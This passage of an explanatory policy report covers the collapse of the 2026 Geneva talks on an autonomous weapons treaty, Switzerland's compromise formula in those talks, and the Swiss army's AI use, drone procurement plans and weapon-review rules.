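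Seven states wanted to move faster, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, names them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Switzerland was not among them. The Stop Killer Robots campaign also asked for a one-year deadline and advised states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

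The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. States therefore disagreed about whether the rules should be legally binding and how quickly to agree on them. The timing matters because armed forces are already deploying the weapons.

### Five days and a night

Russia stalled the conference on its first morning by blocking the agenda because it wanted to restrict statements by observers, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers include the ICRC and campaign groups, but Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine.

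*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had set out its terms the week before. Observers would speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party flagged a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" on observers' statements, and Germany and other EU members thought it would undermine the president's authority. Even the United States, Russia's ally on the main question, objected to the terms.

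Russia had made a similar demand in 2024, and the parties held that year's annual meeting informally as a result (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2026 demand also led to informal talks, and from Tuesday the delegations discussed autonomous weapons in rounds behind closed doors.

Most of what is known about those rounds comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report in the newsletter of the organisation Lex International. Løvold wants a treaty and thinks states should now pursue one outside the CCW, so the report's judgements are partisan, but it quotes the drafts in detail.

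Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Switzerland had asked for both codification and further rules, but this draft made further rules optional.

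The conference ran past its deadline, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one formula after another:

1. The "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol".
2. This became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
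3. The presumption then disappeared.
4. At about 2:00 the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to both parts of the 2:00 text, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5:00 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and that the talks will continue until 2028.

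### Wollenmann's formula

Wollenmann had tried out a compromise on the first evening, at a reception in the Palais des Nations, according to *Killerroboter* (2026) in the Zurich weekly WOZ. He showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone proposing that states open the way to negotiations now and decide later whether the agreement should be legally or politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went on to the American and Russian representatives.

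This is the clearest sign of how far Switzerland would go toward legally binding rules. It was willing to start negotiations without any assurance that they would produce such rules. Schialer's draft offered more than that, and the seven states wanted much more.

The adopted mandate matches the first half of the formula only loosely, because it avoids the word "negotiate", but it matches the second half by leaving legal force open. The text on the screen at 2:00 was closer to Wollenmann's proposal, and Russia rejected it. The resemblance does not show that the final wording came from Switzerland. The GGE's 2023 mandate had already left the nature of the instrument open, and negotiators who cannot agree on legal force often postpone the question.

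"Elaborate" seems weaker than "negotiate", although in ordinary English people who draw up an agreed text together are negotiating it. Russia spent a night resisting "negotiate", which suggests that the choice of word mattered. A mandate to negotiate would have committed the parties to bargaining over a text that states could then adopt, whereas Russia can now argue that they never agreed to do so. The new mandate is still a small advance on the one from 2023, because the GGE's task then was to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and the parties are now to draw up the instrument itself. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious for Switzerland, because those words summarised the two-tier approach, and keeping the two tiers was one of its own tests in September.

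### Progress or failure?

The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the result the same day. Its press release, which Ziegler reproduces, describes the mandate as one "to begin drafting an instrument" and calls it a "significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ministry had a reason to present the outcome well, because its own ambassador had chaired the conference. The Associated Press was less enthusiastic, and the headline of its report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), includes the words "no firm commitment to rein them in".

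Campaigners judged the outcome more harshly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, argued that delay puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already using the technology. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thought the outcome cast doubt on the CCW as a place to negotiate.

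The ICRC had made its own appeal on 18 November, midway through the conference. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged states not to wait any longer if they wanted people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. It asked for treaty negotiations in 2027, with limits on targets and a ban on weapons aimed at people, but the mandate provides for none of these.

During the conference, Wollenmann had given the main argument for accepting such a result. WOZ quotes the Swiss diplomat describing the talks as one of the last multilateral processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. Wollenmann saw great value in that cooperation itself, given the state of world politics. The United States had by then withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council, but was still taking part in the Geneva talks.

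That argument holds only if the major powers will eventually accept limits in exchange for a say over the text. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September they accepted a common definition and a report on human control, which had not happened at any earlier session. But the United States and Russia also weakened that report, voted against even an open-ended call for negotiations, and kept a veto over whatever the parties draft by 2028.

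A treaty outside the CCW would also have drawbacks, since it would not bind Moscow or Washington and could lose members. In its October 2025 statement, Switzerland deplored recent withdrawals from the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, the two treaties that campaigners usually cite as models. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, nevertheless urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" along the same lines.

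## How do the Swiss armed forces use AI, and what rules bind them?

Switzerland asks other states to keep people in control of autonomous weapons, while its own army is preparing to rely more on drones, robots and AI. The army already uses AI in cyber defence and in some weapons, but little information about those weapons is public. Its attack drones are still at the planning stage. The rules that bind the army's use of AI are mostly general: the law of war, the duty to review new weapons, and the army's internal instructions.

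### What the army already uses

Interne Revision VBS's *Prüfbericht «Entwicklung und Nutzung von KI-Systemen im VBS»* (2025), an internal audit dated 5 December, reports that the defence ministry (VBS in German) and the army have used AI for several years in cyber defence and in specific weapon systems, for example to recognise targets, support decisions and navigate. Only a weapon that both recognises a target and attacks it by itself would be autonomous in the Geneva sense. The auditors did not name the systems or say which functions they combine. The audit also excluded autonomous weapons, their components and their development, as well as the AI used by military intelligence.

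The auditors found little AI in regular use in the areas they examined. Most of the ministry's own applications were still in planning or testing in mid-2025. Its offices rated their AI maturity between the first and second of five levels, roughly between experiments and first pilots. They lacked good data and specialists, and nobody had a complete list of the ministry's AI projects.

Much of the research is about making decisions faster. In 2024 armasuisse, the federal armaments office, set up a centre for AI and simulation. One of its aims is to speed up the chain from sensors through intelligence and command to a strike, according to armasuisse's *Inside S+T* (2025). The centre mostly builds laboratory set-ups and prototypes. In the AI4Wargaming project, software uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to devise new tactics and support decision-makers. AI4CombatTraining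 applies the same method to air force pilots' tactical training.

NJÖRD, one of the more mature tools, generates fictional news reports for command exercises and has nothing to do with weapons. In the feasibility study, researchers tested four open-source language models on a scenario with 75 events, 73 of which needed roughly five to thirty reports each, in several languages. Exercise staff can now enter a few key facts and get hundreds of reports within minutes, which used to take days. In 2025 IBM was developing the prototype into a finished product.

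The sample report that armasuisse printed misstates the cause of interruptions in the military network. The staff had entered that a failure of civilian radar across Europe was causing them. The model's output instead attributed them to technical faults and overloaded communication links, and described the civilian problem as having no effect on the military situation. This mistake is harmless in an exercise, but the army's cyber command also wants to use prompts to filter its situation picture, where the same mistake could mislead a commander.

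### What the army plans to buy

The Federal Council (Bundesrat) wants to close gaps in the army's capabilities partly with new technology. Its armaments policy strategy of 20 June 2025, *Die Rüstungspolitik der Schweiz im Wandel*, gives AI, unmanned systems and quantum technology a major role in this. The strategy mentions loitering munitions as an example of how technology with civilian origins is changing war. The Federal Council also wants Switzerland to be able to develop the most important technologies at least partly by itself.

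The broader Security Policy Strategy 2026 went out for consultation on 12 December 2025. The ministry's covering letter (VBS, *Sicherheitspolitische Strategie der Schweiz 2026*, 2025) lists the main new elements, including a stronger focus on defence, closer cooperation with other armed forces, and economic and technological security. AI and autonomous weapons are not on the list.

The defence guidelines that the Bundesrat (2026) derived from this strategy are more concrete. The army is to quickly set up a first drone battalion, staffed by part-time militia soldiers, for reconnaissance and for attacking targets. The battalion would, for example, shoot down attack drones with interceptor drones. A new drones and robotics command will lead the change, and the army will not replace its tanks and other heavy weapons one for one. Drones and robots may support soldiers in their current tasks or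 take over those tasks. In the guidelines' chapter on drones and robotics, the Bundesrat does not say whether this could include choosing a target.

The army has also priced its plans. The table adds up the instalments in *Rüstungsplanung* (Schweizer Armee, 2026), the army's armaments plan as of May 2026.

| Planned item, 2026–2039 | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Short-range air defence, partly against drones | 3,400 |
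| Further medium-range air defence | 3,000 |
| Defence against mini-drones | 2,070 |
| Attack drones of short and medium range | 1,000 |
| Robotics, for example for supply and medical care | 1,000 |
| Drone applications such as sensors and communications | 1,000 |
| Expansion of cyber operations | 700 |
| Sensors that detect and track small drones | 450 |

These are selected items from a plan worth about 52 billion francs. The Swiss army intends to spend more than twice as much on finding and stopping small drones as on attack drones. This spending is not certain, because the plan assumes that army spending will rise to 1% of GDP by 2032, that the government will find extra revenue, and that a new armaments fund will be able to borrow. Oetiker (2026) reports in *Federal Council requests around four billion francs for army expansion* that the Federal Council requested a smaller sum in March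 2026, about 3.4 billion francs, mainly for air defence, drone protection and cyber capabilities.

The decisions left to people would differ from system to system. Reconnaissance drones such as the ADS 15, which is also in the plan, collect information, and a person has to decide on any attack. Robots that carry ammunition or wounded soldiers do not select targets. An attack drone can be remote-controlled or autonomous, and the same budget line covers both.

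Air defence comes closest to the Geneva definition. According to *Air2030*, a draft VBS press release, parliament has approved the purchase of two ground-based systems, Patriot and IRIS-T SLM. In such systems, radar tracks an incoming aircraft or missile, and software classifies it and calculates how to intercept it. A person makes the final decision if the crew approves each launch, but if the crew switches to an automatic mode, the system meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The armaments plan does not settle how much of this process Swiss crews may automate.

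### Which rules apply

Switzerland has no general AI law. The War Material Act bans nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but not autonomous weapons. The federal administration has had a strategy for its own use of AI since March 2025, but the strategy exempts the army's mission-critical systems, as the defence ministry's internal audit unit, Interne Revision VBS, noted. Those systems come under the Military Act, the army's own strategies and a ministry directive of 13 October 2025 on mission-critical IT.

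In December 2024 the National Council sent the government Postulate 24.4265, asking for a strategy to counter threats from autonomous weapons and AI. As of mid-2025 the army had no AI strategy. It planned to respond with a basic paper, "KI in der Schweizer Armee" ("AI in the Swiss Armed Forces"), which was due at the end of 2025 and was to set out its first measures for dealing with AI. In describing the paper, the ministry did not say whether any of these measures concern the choice of targets.

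Martin Pfister, the defence minister, gave the ministry (VBS) until the end of 2026 to carry out the auditors' recommendations, which include an AI action plan and better training. His letter of 27 January 2026, *Umsetzung der Empfehlungen aus der IT-Prüfung*, also records the army's view that its mission-critical systems are exempt from the recommendations. So the systems where human control matters most are outside both the federal AI strategy and the follow-up to the audit. There are good reasons to keep military systems under separate rules, but outsiders may not be able to read those rules and would have to take them on trust.

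The most important check on a new weapon is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Switzerland. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty therefore covers foreign products such as Patriot as well as Swiss ones. However, each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results.

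Switzerland has promoted these reviews in Geneva. At the GGE's first session in 2017, it submitted a paper with the Netherlands, "Weapons Review Mechanisms" (listed by Reaching Critical Will as WP.5). By 2022, Switzerland and 22 other states were describing national reviews as useful but insufficient.

Weapons that learn are hard to review. A reviewer examines a particular design for a particular use. A rifle stays much the same afterwards, but engineers can retrain a drone's recognition software every month. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident that the software mistakes a tractor for a tank less than once in 1,000 encounters. They need about 3,000 test encounters without a mistake, because software that errs once in 1,000 would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If engineers then retrain the software to cope with snow, those results describe an older version,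 and the new one may find more tanks but also start to mistake snowploughs for tanks and attack them.

Swiss plans would make this problem more frequent. Large armaments purchases take seven to twelve years on average, according to the Federal Council's 2025 strategy, but the 2026 guidelines call for shorter procurement cycles so that the army can keep up with drone technology. One remedy is to freeze the software before deployment and repeat the relevant tests after every update. This would also fit Switzerland's 2024 proposal to ban weapons that change their own programme without human validation. However, frozen software that reviewers tested on open ground may still fail in a village.

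### The summit in A Coruña

The Geneva talks do not cover military AI outside weapons, but a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) does. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Pälvi Pulli, the deputy state secretary for security policy, led a Swiss delegation from the defence and foreign ministries, according to *Deputy State Secretary for Security Policy attends Summit on Responsible Use* (2026), from the defence ministry's State Secretariat for Security Policy (SEPOS).

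The delegation's priorities were using AI lawfully and responsibly, and putting into practice principles that states had already recognised. Switzerland also moderated a panel on how to uphold international humanitarian law when armed forces use AI. It wanted the discussion to continue within the UN in Geneva, as it also prefers for autonomous weapons. SEPOS issued its statement as the summit opened, so the statement does not record whether Switzerland endorsed the outcome document.

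At home, SEPOS had been less keen on written principles. It argued in its reply to the auditors that the ministry should encourage orderly testing of AI and not let writing strategies slow innovation. That is reasonable for translation software, but for weapons someone has to decide what the tests must show before they begin.

### Do the army's plans fit the diplomatic position?

The army argues for new technology partly because of gaps in its equipment and air defences. According to the Bundesrat, it can fully equip only four of its 17 infantry battalions, and its present air defences cannot stop cruise or ballistic missiles. Unmanned systems can enter dangerous areas without putting soldiers at risk. They can also be cheaper, which is partly why the justice and police ministry supported replacing armoured vehicles and other heavy equipment with drones and robotics (EJPD, 2026).

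These are good arguments for unmanned systems, but not all of them support autonomy. A remote-controlled drone protects its operator just as well as an autonomous one. A small army gains from autonomy if one person can supervise ten drones instead of steering one. The strongest argument for autonomy is speed, which the Federal Council's 2022 strategy cited for missile defence. Autonomy also helps in electronic warfare, since a drone that depends on a radio link may be useless once the enemy jams it.

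A drone without an operator can still be deceived. In 2011 Iran may have captured an American RQ-170 spy drone by feeding it false GPS signals that made it land in Iran as if at its home base. *Drohnen und Roboter in den Streitkräften*, a book by Vörös, Schäfli and Höpflinger, describes this case and some deadlier failures. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot system, the type Switzerland has ordered, shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 over Iraq because of human and technical errors. In 2007 a South African 35 mm anti-aircraft gun in automatic mode killed nine soldiers and badly injured fourteen.

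Critics can fairly conclude from the accidents that even defensive weapons need strict limits, but the accidents do not show that having a person in the loop is enough. The air defence system of the American warship *Vincennes* was in a semi-automatic mode when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Vörös and colleagues point out that some analysts blamed the crew, others blamed the way the system presented information, and some thought more automation could have prevented the human errors.

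The army's plans are compatible in principle with the Swiss position. Interceptor drones, which attack other drones, resemble the short-range defences that the Federal Council called uncontroversial in 2022. Attack drones are also compatible if an operator chooses each target. Even drones that choose their own targets could fall into Switzerland's second tier.

In 2022 the government held that machines must not take over decisions that could directly affect human life or death. In 2026 it expects drones and robots to take over some of the work of soldiers, and the Schweizer Armee wants "autonomous systems" for its troops between 2036 and 2039. That phrase could mean an unarmed supply vehicle or a weapon, so the government has left open whether these plans conflict with its 2022 position. Even without autonomous weapons, faster decision support could weaken human control if commanders have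 so little time that they simply approve what the software suggests.

The planned attack drones will probably be the first practical test. The army or armasuisse will have to specify what these drones must be able to do and whether they may continue an attack after losing contact with the operator. Switzerland's Geneva proposals give no figures, so these requirements will also have to set any limits on area and duration.
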